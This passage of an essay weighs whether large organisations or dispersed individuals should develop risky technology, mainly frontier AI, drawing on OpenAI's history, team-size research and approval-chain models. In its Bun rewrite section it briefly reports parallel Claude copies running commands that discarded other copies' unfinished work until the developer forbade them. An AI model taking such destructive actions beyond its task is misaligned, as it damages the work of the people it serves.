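# Should Risky Technology Be Developed by Large Organisations or by Dispersed Individuals?

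## The question and the main positions

Some technologies can do great harm if their builders make a mistake or give them to the wrong user. Examples include nuclear reactors, engineered viruses and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which is the most debated at present. People have long disagreed about who should develop such technologies. One option is large organisations, meaning firms, state programmes or laboratories with layers of management, where one person's decision needs other people's approval. The other is dispersed developers, meaning individuals and small groups who can each build or release the technology without anyone else's permission.

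In the simplest version of the dispute, large organisations are slow but supervised, while individuals are fast and free. Speed and freedom are advantages for most technologies, but for dangerous ones it is unclear which arrangement is better. A six-month committee review gives people time to notice a flaw, but it may also delay the repair of a flaw that everyone already knows about. An individual developer can publish a warning the same day, but can release something dangerous just as easily.

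People who agree on the facts can still draw opposite conclusions from them. Tom Davidson, an AI governance researcher, and his co-authors listed extra bureaucracy as one reason a centralised AI project might not lengthen the American lead over China. A reader objected that bureaucracy should count in favour of centralising, because slower development would leave more time to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. Davidson called that position reasonable, but did not favour bureaucracy that lowers competence and slows all work, not just the dangerous work.

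### What makes a technology risky

In this dispute, a technology counts as risky only if it could cause large, hard-to-reverse harm to people who did not choose the risk.

The risks of a new technology can fall mainly on its developers or on outsiders too. In Sam Altman's *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future* (2016), the entrepreneur Elon Musk put the original odds of success for his rocket company, SpaceX, below 10 per cent and said he had accepted that he would probably lose everything. Bankruptcy would have cost Musk and his backers their money but left the rest of the world much as it was. In September 2026, *Path to Astra*, from the AI developer OpenAI, rated one of the company's models "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That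 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, another OpenAI model helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. Nobody outside the company had known about 588 of them. OpenAI passed its critical findings to the people who maintain Linux, so the work helped defenders in this case, but the owners of those servers had no say in whether anyone should build such a model.

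Trial and error is a sensible way to learn only when people can recover from the errors. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* favours releasing successively stronger systems and correcting course after each one, to avoid situations with only one chance to get things right. The release of GPT-2 supports this approach, since OpenAI hesitated over releasing the language model in 2019 and Altman now thinks the worry was misplaced. But the approach would not work for a virus, which nobody can call back once it has begun to spread.

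### The AI vocabulary

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, its parameters or "weights", which a training process adjusts until the model performs well. Training requires computing power, or "compute", from thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. There are few of them because developing such models is so expensive. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, put the cost of training a powerful model at about $100 million. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, wrote that the full cost of a new frontier model runs into the billions.

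Most people use a frontier model by sending text to a company's computers and receiving an answer. The company keeps the weights and can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. When OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the larger would run on a single Nvidia chip and the smaller on a laptop. Open weights worry people who fear misuse because whoever downloads the model decides what it does.

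Dispersed AI development depends in practice on much richer organisations. Individuals and small groups can seldom afford to train a frontier model, so they alter open-weight models that those organisations have released. Howard hoped that volunteers would avoid this dependence by pooling the graphics chips in their home computers, but the rise in training costs since 2023 has made that harder.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, though some definitions are stricter than others. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* defines it as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially every economically relevant mental task.

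### Four things that vary separately

People debating whether large organisations or individuals should develop risky technology tend to conflate four questions: how big each developer is, how many independent developers there are, who may use the finished technology, and who supervises the developers.

The clearest distinction is between the size of developers and their number. Centralisation means reducing the number of independent developers, at the extreme to one, so a field of five huge rival firms is not centralised. Merging them would centralise the field even if everyone's daily work stayed the same. The number of developers can also grow without the addition of a large one, as it did when OpenAI was founded. OpenAI had about 40 people in September 2016.

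Who may use the technology is a separate choice from who develops it, and the same developer can choose differently for different models. One company let anyone download its models in August 2025, then in November 2026 gave GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers. Neither decision changed the number of developers. AI Safety Cape Town's *The Impact of Decentralising AI on the US-China Arms Race* shows how easily the two choices are confused. It compares "privatized and centralized" AI with "open-source and decentralized" AI, but its main example of the decentralised kind is Llama, a family of models from Meta, the owner of Facebook and one of the largest companies in the world. Meta let many people use the models but developed them itself.

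The same government officials could supervise one developer or several. A commenter on *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard*, a March 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, described two ways the United States government might take charge of AI. It could create a new body modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, or it could leave the existing companies in place and station officials inside them as resident inspectors with a share in decisions. Ownership can also vary. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* describes one or more private ventures, open to investors from many countries, working under rules that a government sets.

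These distinctions limit what any single piece of evidence can prove. Evidence that layers of management catch errors, for example, is a reason to prefer big developers to small ones, but not to prefer one big developer to five.

### The main positions

Another commenter on the same LessWrong post argued for consolidation, in which AI researchers would move into larger, better monitored, more bureaucratic organisations that work slowly and carefully under compulsory oversight. The commenter saw no way to bring this about, because independent researchers and small groups would not all volunteer for it. They guessed that a big laboratory was four or five times as likely as a small group or an individual to make the final breakthrough to AGI, but this did little to reassure them, since the inventor might announce the discovery before anyone could decide to keep it quiet. The proposal does not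 specify how many such organisations there should be.

The best-known statement of the opposite view came from OpenAI, which began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *OpenAI Announced* (2015) that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The founders therefore attached a condition to wide distribution, though they left it vague. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words the next day, but the version now on the company's site, OpenAI (2015), lacks the word "safely". The founders also promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage researchers to publish.

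They explained their reasons better in interviews. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member, told Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, that a big for-profit company with a monopoly would have incentives out of line with the good of humanity, and that it was probably safer to have more experts who knew what the others were doing. Karpathy was more cautious when Fan asked about a discovery that might lead to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He said the laboratory would have to talk about it and had no obligation to share everything, which made its name something of a misnomer. The following year, Musk told Altman that even if the owners of a uniquely powerful AI meant well, a dictator or an intelligence agency could steal it from them. I think most readers would agree that this is a better argument than the one about corporate greed, because it holds even if the owners are good people.

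OpenAI's position then shifted, partly over money. OpenAI (2024) dates the change to early 2017, when its leaders concluded that AGI would take billions of dollars a year, far more than a non-profit could raise. It also includes an email in which Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the work got closer to its goal. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, and chose which emails to include. But in its 2018 Charter, written before the lawsuit, the company had already said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. It also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, in effect a promise that there would be fewer developers at the most dangerous moment.

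Altman later moved part of the way back. In a remark reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, he said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, and that not all his colleagues agreed. OpenAI then released downloadable models in August 2025. In April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people would hold that power in a decentralised way. He wanted the decentralised outcome, though he said OpenAI might at times have to trade some of its users' freedom for society's resilience. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that this omits a third option, many competing providers. The part of the 2015 programme that survives is mostly wide use, with exceptions such as GPT-6 Cyber.

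Others now argue more firmly than OpenAI does for spreading the technology. Howard opposes licences for developing AI models and would regulate risky uses of them instead. Konwinski wants a research commons with public and philanthropic money and frontier-scale compute, so that scientists can work at the frontier without joining a private laboratory. Such a commons would itself be a large organisation, so the proposal mainly widens who may take part. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), Asawa and Gonzalez accept that fears of misuse and of concentrated power are both legitimate, and call for public-interest institutions that would share frontier knowledge without releasing every model to everyone.

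A third group wants a single, supervised international project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes one facility with a monopoly on advanced AI and a moratorium on such work everywhere else. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, also favours a monopoly, in law or in practice, provided the arrangement stops the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

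Finally, some people think that no one should build the most advanced systems yet. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines treaties that would restrict development and the conditions under which states could lift the restrictions, such as the creation of a closely monitored global project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of a halt, would go as far as airstrikes on unauthorised data centres, according to Howard, who opposes the idea. On this view, it is too early to choose between large organisations and individuals, because neither is ready to build these systems.

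### The claims in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much danger a given amount of freedom is worth. Much of it, though, rests on claims about how organisations and technologies behave, and for these there is evidence:

- Large organisations develop technology more slowly than small groups do, and the extra time makes the result safer.
- A chain of managers who must all say yes stops more dangerous projects than a crowd of independent people, any one of whom can go ahead alone.
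- Adding rival developers pushes each of them to trade safety for speed.
- Large organisations find their own mistakes before these cause harm. (Critics claim that they hide them.)
- Governments can supervise a few firms better than they can supervise thousands of individuals.
- When a dangerous capability reaches many people, attackers gain more from it than defenders.
- If a few firms employ most of the experts, too few people outside are able to check their work.
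- A small number of developers would gain a degree of power that the rest of society could no longer check.

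## Whether large organisations really are slower

People who want large organisations to develop dangerous technology often argue that the slowness of these organisations is an advantage. This argument holds only if large organisations really are slower and the extra time makes the technology safer. Large organisations are slower at some kinds of work and faster at others, so the common-sense view that they are slower is too simple.

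### What slows a large organisation

Suppose everyone on a project may need to talk to everyone else. A project of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, since each person can pair with n − 1 others and n(n − 1) counts every pair twice. Ten people make 45 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. If every pair talked for ten minutes a week, each person would spend an hour and a half talking on the ten-person project and more than eight hours, a full working day, on the fifty-person project.

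Organisations appoint managers partly to avoid this. If everyone except the head has one manager, fifty people need only 49 reporting lines. But messages then pass through more people. In a 57-person organisation with a head, seven managers and seven engineers under each manager, an engineer who wants a change from another team officially has to go through their own manager, the head and the other team's manager, and any of the three may be away or misunderstand the request. In practice engineers phone each other, which works well unless the change needs a signature.

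Approval requirements create queues. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a rough estimate of the delay. If requests arrive at random and vary widely in the time they need, the average time to get an answer, including the review, is the average review time divided by the share of the reviewer's time that is free. A reviewer who needs one day per request and is busy half the time will answer in two days on average. One who is busy 90 per cent of the time will take ten. Four such reviewers in a row will take forty days, and someone is examining the project on only four of those days. Real offices don't follow the formula exactly, but the people whose approval matters most tend to be busy, which means that much of the delay is time spent waiting in queues.

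Large firms may also have less to gain from a new product, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962 and now called the replacement effect. Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year from a product and could develop a better one that would earn $150 million a year and make the old one obsolete. The firm would gain only $50 million a year, because it would be taking customers from itself. A newcomer with no old product would gain the full $150 million. If development cost the equivalent of $80 million a year, only the newcomer would go ahead. But if the established firm expected a newcomer to launch the product anyway, it would expect to lose the $100 million whatever it did, so it would have more reason to develop the product itself. The effect is therefore strongest for a monopolist, and probably weak in today's AI market, where every firm expects its rivals to launch something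 better.

Some established firms have been slow even with their own inventions. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark described in 1990 how Xerox, which had invented the core technology of copiers, responded when competitors brought out much smaller and more reliable machines in the mid-1970s. Xerox took almost eight years to launch a competitive small copier and lost half its market share in that time. Engineers at RCA, the American radio maker, built a prototype transistor radio in the 1950s, but the company saw little reason to pursue it. Sony then entered the American market with transistor radios made under licence from RCA. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but newer companies such as OpenAI led the way in turning it into products. Neither Xerox nor Google was short of money or engineers, so the delays probably had more to do with habit,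 internal politics and a preference for pleasing existing customers.

### What money and specialists make faster

Habit and paperwork matter less when the work needs something that only a rich organisation can buy. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025, and they expected the figure to reach $650 billion in 2026 as the companies built more data centres. Konwinski estimates that a single new frontier model costs billions of dollars. An individual may have a better idea than anyone at these companies, and may even write the code for it in a weekend, but without the chips the idea has to wait until a company takes it up or the cost falls.

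Large organisations can also have people with different skills work at the same time, while a lone developer has to do one job after another. Some projects are out of reach without this, such as the detection of gravitational waves (ripples in space-time), which took a global collaboration called LIGO. Schneier and Sanders cite LIGO to argue that strong institutions are a better use of money than the enormous pay technology firms offer a few star researchers. Their argument isn't limited to giant companies. One of their examples is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities built with the national supercomputing centre. Its weights, training data and development process are open. Its makers wanted a trustworthy model for industry and public administration and did not try to compete with the most advanced models.

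One person can work very quickly when equipment is not the obstacle. The programmer Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, alone in a year, before language models could help (Sumner 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). People now download its command-line program more than 22 million times a month. But Sumner added that projects this ambitious are usually abandoned. This weakens any argument based on famous solo developers, because the ones who gave up are much harder to find and count.

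### What studies of teams and firms found

Researchers seldom measure speed directly. Mostly they count papers, patents and citations, which makes their results relevant but not decisive.

*Team size matters* (Larivière, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2014) provides the broadest evidence in favour of size. It covers 32.5 million papers from 1900 to 2011 and 515 million citations, comparing each paper with the average for its field and year and excluding self-citations. In the natural and medical sciences, papers with more authors received more citations, up to about 45 authors, where the curve flattened. In the social sciences and humanities it flattened at about 20. The team size needed for a given level of impact also rose over the century. In 1919 papers with three authors received twice the world average number of citations, but by 2009 only papers with more than 21 authors did. Larivière and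 colleagues suspect that big problems need experts with complementary skills and shared equipment such as particle accelerators, though they did not test this.

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, were interested in what kind of contribution a team makes. They used a score called the disruption index. For any paper, it sorts later papers into three groups: those that cite the paper but none of its references (call their number F), those that cite the paper together with at least one of its references (B), and those that cite the references but not the paper (R). The score is

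D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

If 60 later papers fall into the first group, 20 into the second and 20 into the third, D is 40/100, or 0.4. A score near 1 means that later authors cite the paper but not the work it built on. A score near −1 means that they nearly always cite it alongside that earlier work, which indicates that the paper developed an existing idea.

Wu and colleagues computed this for more than 43 million journal articles, and applied the same idea to American patents and to software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70 per cent for papers, 30 per cent for patents and 50 per cent for software. A lone author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5 per cent by citations, but 72 per cent more likely to write one in the top 5 per cent by disruption. About two thirds of the effect remained when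 they compared the same scientists' work in larger and smaller teams and allowed for subject. The exceptions to the pattern were fields such as engineering and computing, where people publish mainly at conferences, which the database did not cover. So the evidence from papers is weakest in the fields closest to AI.

A minor finding by Wu and colleagues was that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams. The researchers suggested that funders might choose cautious proposals, or that a team might stick to a plan once it had promised one. If so, a team's size matters less than whether it must answer to someone for a plan.

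This does not contradict Larivière's result, because a paper can be very influential without changing a field's direction. Wu and colleagues give the example of a 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that appears at extremely low temperatures. It helped win Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize, but later authors almost always cite it together with the work it extended. In Wu and colleagues' data, ten-person teams were 50 per cent more likely than lone authors to produce a top-cited paper but much less likely to produce a highly disruptive one. Large teams' work also drew attention sooner because it dealt with recent, popular topics, while small teams more often went back to older ideas and waited longer for recognition. James Evans, one of the co-authors, argued in the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should behave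 like venture capitalists and back many small, largely separate efforts, most of which will fail.

In October 2026, Huang and Xie seriously challenged the finding about disruption in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. They pointed out that larger teams cite more references, and that a longer reference list lowers the index almost automatically, because a later author is more likely to happen to cite one of the listed papers too. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as long as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size. They also devised a measure that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. Its mean rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it distinguished prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the old index did.

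Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month with *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). Lingfei Wu had also co-written the original study. The Bose–Einstein paper scores −0.55 on the old index, which fits a paper that extended another group's discovery, but +0.61 on the new measure. The scores differ because most papers cite a few famous works and many little-known ones. A little-known reference almost always produces a high score, and the new measure gives it as much weight as a famous one. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the old index, and 106 of those had positive scores on the new measure. Lin, Yang and Wu also found that, among papers with equal numbers of references, teams were still more likely than single authors to write strongly developmental papers, meaning those in the lowest 5 per cent on the old index.

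I don't think either side has settled the matter. Lin and colleagues are right that spotting Nobel papers shows a measure can detect importance, not that it can detect a change of direction. But their own test shows only that teams write more of the strongly developmental papers, and teams could write more of the strongly disruptive ones as well. Huang and Xie analysed only scientific publications, so their work doesn't affect the older results on patents and software. All of these studies also count authors, so three researchers at Google count as a small team despite working in a very large organisation.

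In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, Bernstein (2015) studied what happens to inventions across a whole firm after it sells shares on the stock market. Comparing firms before and after they go public would mislead, because firms may go public just after a breakthrough and would have become less inventive anyway. So Bernstein looked at firms that had all applied to go public, some of which then withdrew. Whether a firm went through with it depended partly on how the NASDAQ stock index moved in the two months after the application, which should have little other connection to the firm's inventions over the next five years. Bernstein also checked that NASDAQ movements outside those two months did not predict later innovation.

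Going public cut the novelty of firms' inventions by about 40 per cent, as measured by citations to their patents, while the number of patents did not change. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less original work. The firms also began to buy other companies. Bernstein found that within five years, bought-in patents made up almost a third of their holdings and were of higher quality than the firms' own. Going public is not the same as growing large, but it does give managers more people to answer to, and Bernstein found some evidence that worries about their careers made them cautious. This shift towards conventional projects would not necessarily make a dangerous field safer, because the firms went on acquiring new technology and much of the inventing happened elsewhere.

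### What AI agents change

AI agents are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human help. They let one person do work that used to need a team, and so avoid many of the meetings. Large software rewrites are the best-documented cases so far.

Programmers have long advised against rewriting a working program from scratch. By 2026 Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, and mistakes in managing memory caused many of its crashes. The Rust language rejects many such mistakes before a program can run. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would need about a year to translate Bun into Rust. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for about $165,000 at public prices.

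Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and turned the results into a guide. He tried the procedure on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. At peak, about 64 copies were running at once. A group of 64 people would have 2,016 pairwise links to maintain. The copies didn't need to talk to each other because they worked from the same guide, but about two minutes into the full run, some of them ran commands that set aside or discarded other copies' unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands.

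The finished code passed all of Bun's tests, which make more than a million separate checks, before Sumner merged it into the main version. It still had 19 known regressions, or faults that the old program did not have, and the team has since fixed them all. The new code also removed 128 bugs from the previous version.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, worked more slowly when it rewrote the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, drove most of the work with a team behind him. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he wrote that the project would have been unaffordable before agents. By his own accounting, it cost about $120,000 in AI usage and took three weeks of his time. He thought a whole team would once have needed a year or two. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) put the result at more than 800,000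 lines of Rust, close to the 780,000 or so in the new Bun.

But the calendar time was 14.5 weeks, more than nine times as long as Bun's. The engineers replaced one component at a time, and InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reported that they divided the work into 128 pull requests, batches of changes that others can examine before they are added. Both people and automated tests checked the code. The team shipped 135 releases during the migration, so it never had to switch all users to an untried program at once.

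Neither man was an independent developer. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that the public could not yet use. Toub had Microsoft's support. The cases suggest that a large organisation can now hand a big job to one person and avoid much of the internal communication that would slow the work down. A small company could do the same if it had $165,000 and access to a good enough model. Such tools therefore weaken the link between an organisation's size and its slowness, but they don't give a small group the data centres it would need to train a frontier model.

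Agents are also unusually well suited to rewrites. As Engineer's Codex points out, the existing program serves as a specification, so anyone can check whether the new one behaves the same way, although agents tend to miss behaviour that nobody wrote down. A new product has no existing version to check against, so I'd be careful about assuming that designing a new drug or a safer AI system would speed up by as much.

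### Whether slower means safer

Some readers of the essay by Davidson and his co-authors thought it had missed the main argument for a single AI project, which was that centralisation would slow progress enormously. The slowdown is less certain than it sounds, because pooling the companies' chips might speed up the work by more than the extra bureaucracy would slow it down.

Commenters also argued about nuclear history. One granted that the Manhattan Project had sped up work on the atomic bomb, since almost nobody in the West had been working on one before. This is an overstatement, as Britain already had a programme, but the American project did bring far more money. The same commenter thought nuclear fusion showed the opposite, because many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s and progress became very slow after the field centralised. Another commenter replied that fusion had needed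 better magnets and materials, so the difficulty of the problem probably caused the centralisation. The counterargument was that supporters of ever larger tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold hot fuel in a magnetic field, had won most of the government money for half a century, which stopped most research on other designs. If that is correct, centralisation slowed fusion by closing off alternatives. The same process in AI could leave safer designs undiscovered along with dangerous ones.

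Even if centralisation did slow AI down, Davidson's objection to bureaucracy that lowers competence would still apply, because such bureaucracy would also make safety researchers worse at their jobs.

A commenter on the same essay suggested comparing projects at the same level of capability rather than on the same date. This is the right comparison for safety, because the danger depends on what a system can do. The comparison should therefore look at how much useful safety work people have finished by the time the dangerous system is ready.

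Suppose a project would finish in 24 months, and its own staff complete one major safety test a month. Outside researchers complete one useful test every two months, and the project's bureaucracy does not affect them. The table shows the effects of different kinds of delay. The numbers are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on them.

| What happens to the project | Months to finish | Tests by its own staff | Tests by outsiders | Total |
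|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 24 | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| All work runs at half speed | 48 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Only work on capabilities runs at half speed | 48 | 48 | 24 | 72 |
| Capabilities at half speed, safety work at a third | 48 | 16 | 24 | 40 |

When everything slows equally, the project's own staff finish the same number of tests, only later. All the extra tests come from outsiders, who keep working at their normal pace. This seems to me the best argument for general slowness, and it has merit, since laws and public understanding can also catch up in the meantime. It fails if the outsiders cannot access the system they need to test, or if another developer who did not slow down finishes in month 30. Delay that hinders safety staff most adds only four tests in two more years, all of them by outsiders. Slowing only the work on capabilities doubles the total number of tests.

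The Bun rewrite shows how general delay can make things worse. Bun already had memory errors, and rewriting it by hand would have meant a year without security fixes. Sumner thought his team would never have attempted that and would have kept fixing the same kinds of bug one by one. The rewrite also shows that checking does not have to take long. At the peak, copies of Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and two other copies reviewed every line before it went in.

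That review was limited because the writers and reviewers were copies of the same model and may well have had the same blind spots. Most of the 19 regressions came from code that looks identical in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, which an expert in both languages might have caught with more time. GitHub spent some of its extra weeks on this kind of human checking and some on changing one component at a time, so that a mistake would do less damage. Toub's team could explain what its delay was for, whereas four managers with forty days of queues between them could account for only four of those days.

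The timing of the delay also matters. Tests on an early, weak AI system may reveal little about a later one, so a delay just before a dangerous capability arrives is probably more useful than one early on. Davidson and his co-authors made the related point that, in the rivalry between the United States and China, a country with a longer lead has more room to slow down later. A project that was slow from the start might have used up its lead by then, and would have to either skip the final tests or let a rival develop the capability first.

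## Who can approve a dangerous project: one chain of command or many independent deciders

Managers in a chain of approvals can reject a request as well as delay it. Supporters of large organisations can therefore argue that the chain might stop dangerous projects even if every manager replied within an hour.

The standard analysis comes from the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1984). In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, they assumed that everyone who judges projects approves some bad ones and rejects some good ones, then worked out how these mistakes add up when the same people are organised in different ways. In what they called a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy it needs approval from only one of several independent deciders.

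### The same two people in two arrangements

Suppose each screener, a person or firm that judges projects, independently approves a certain project with probability p. In a two-level hierarchy, the lower screener passes approved projects up to the higher one, so the project goes ahead only if both approve it, which has probability p². In a polyarchy of two firms, a project that one firm rejects can go to the other. Both reject it with probability (1 − p)², so it goes ahead with probability 1 − (1 − p)², or p(2 − p).

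The polyarchy's chance of approving a project exceeds the hierarchy's by 2p(1 − p), which is the chance that the two screeners disagree. The arrangement matters only when they disagree, in which case the polyarchy approves the project and the hierarchy rejects it. A dangerous new technology is likely to produce many projects that screeners disagree about.

In one example, two screeners each independently approve a good project with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.2. Out of 100 good and 100 bad projects, a polyarchy, where one approval is enough, accepts 91 good and 36 bad on average, while a hierarchy, where both must approve, accepts 49 good and 4 bad. The polyarchy therefore accepts 42 more good projects and 32 more bad ones, which is a net benefit if a bad project loses about as much as a good one gains.

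Sah and Stiglitz gave a general formula for this. Suppose there are N projects, a share α of them good, and that a good project gains x₁ and a bad one loses x₂. The polyarchy's expected profit then exceeds the hierarchy's by

2N[p₁(1 − p₁)αx₁ − p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − α)x₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances that one screener approves a good project and a bad one. In the example, p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.21 and p₂(1 − p₂) is 0.16. If half of all projects are good, the hierarchy does better once a bad project costs more than about 1.3 times what a good one gains. If nine in ten are good, the bad project has to cost about 12 times as much. If only one in ten is good, the hierarchy wins even when a bad project costs just 15 per cent of what a good one gains.

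Sah and Stiglitz leaned towards polyarchy. A firm in a polyarchy, they argued, knows that other firms have already rejected some of the proposals it sees, so it has reason to set a higher bar. A bureau in a hierarchy can set a lower one, because another bureau will also check. In the version they solved exactly, with equal gains and losses, polyarchy earned more whenever fewer than half of the projects were good. But that version limited how far a screener could misjudge a project, so a firm could set its bar high enough to reject every bad one.

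They also found that polyarchy compared more favourably with hierarchy when the proposals included a long tail of terrible ones. Their model assumes that screeners are more likely to reject worse projects, so the terrible ones seldom get through under either arrangement. That assumption is reasonable for bad business ideas, but a flaw in a reactor or an AI system may be invisible to everyone who approves it, however much damage it will do later.

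When the stakes are very high, two levels of approval are far too few. Suppose half of all projects are good and a bad one does 1,000 times as much harm as a good one does good. A two-level hierarchy would approve 4 per cent of the bad projects, and these would do so much harm that it would be better to approve nothing. Approving projects would be worthwhile on average only with at least six levels of equally good screeners. Six levels would let through about one bad project in 16,000, but only 12 per cent of the good ones.

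*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies committees in which every member judges every project and some minimum number must approve. If nine of the same screeners decide by simple majority, they accept 90 per cent of good projects and 2 per cent of bad ones, which is better than the two-level hierarchy on both counts. However, the committee needs nine reviews for every project, including the hopeless ones that a hierarchy would drop after one. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concluded that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient.

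The arrangement also affects what people propose. An inventor who earns something only when a project goes ahead has a strong reason to bring good projects to the two-level hierarchy. It is about 12 times as likely to accept a good project as a bad one, compared with 2.5 times for the two-firm polyarchy. Sah and Stiglitz showed that this advantage can reverse if inventors earn enough for each idea, accepted or not. In the example, that fixed payment would have to be more than 1.4 times the bonus for acceptance. So a strict chain of approval may discourage bad proposals as well as reject them, at least where people make their living from projects that go ahead.

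### One firm's refusal does not bind the others

A firm's internal hierarchy has no authority over other firms, a point that people who praise the caution of large organisations often overlook. Sah and Stiglitz noted that an economy of many firms is roughly "a polyarchy of hierarchies". A company may require every manager to approve a project, but the project goes ahead if any one company approves it.

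Suppose five AI companies could each take the same dangerous step, and each has two levels of approval and would approve the bad project 4 per cent of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.96 to the fifth power, or about 0.82, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 18 per cent. That is almost as high as the 20 per cent chance if one person decided without a supervisor. With five such people, the chance that at least one goes ahead would be about 67 per cent, so the managers still reduce the risk a great deal.

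| Who can go ahead | Good project goes ahead | Bad project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One individual | 70% | 20% |
| One firm with two levels | 49% | 4% |
| Five individuals | 99.8% | 67% |
| Five firms with two levels each | 97% | 18% |
| Five firms with three levels each | 88% | 4% |

In the bottom row, five firms with three levels of approval let through no more bad projects than a monopoly with two levels, and far more good ones. This takes many more reviewers, and every firm has to keep all three levels. If four firms have three levels and the fifth developer is one person working alone, the chance that the bad project goes ahead rises to about 23 per cent, nearly all of it because of that person.

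The history of chatbots followed this pattern. Google had a working chatbot called Meena by January 2020 and announced a more capable one, LaMDA, in 2021. It did not release either to the general public, partly because its leaders worried about false or offensive answers. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the engineers behind the work, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Google's managers could stop Google's chatbot, but they had no say over anyone else's, and by March 2023 Google had opened a rival, Bard, to the public. (Competition can push a firm to approve what it had refused, which is a separate danger.)

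Google's refusal was a mistake if releasing chatbots was a good project, but Sah and Stiglitz's model applies either way. If the project was good, other firms carried it out despite Google's excessive caution, and if it was bad, Google's caution delayed it by less than three years.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, whereas OpenAI could have withdrawn ChatGPT. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the situation OpenAI faced in August 2025, when it was about to release open-weight models. The larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical know-how that might help someone make a biological weapon. Open-weight models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. By then, OpenAI would have kept little of that know-how from anyone if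 it alone had refused to release its models.

### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied the same problem among people who all want the best for everyone. Each can act alone, and does so if they judge that the action would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value by enough, and this becomes more likely as the number of people grows. This effect is the unilateralist's curse, named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

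In their model, each of N people estimates the true value V of an initiative, and each estimate is off by a random error. The errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. If V is −1, the initiative is harmful, and a person wrongly thinks it beneficial only if their error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent. The chance that at least one of the N people makes that mistake is

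P = 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ

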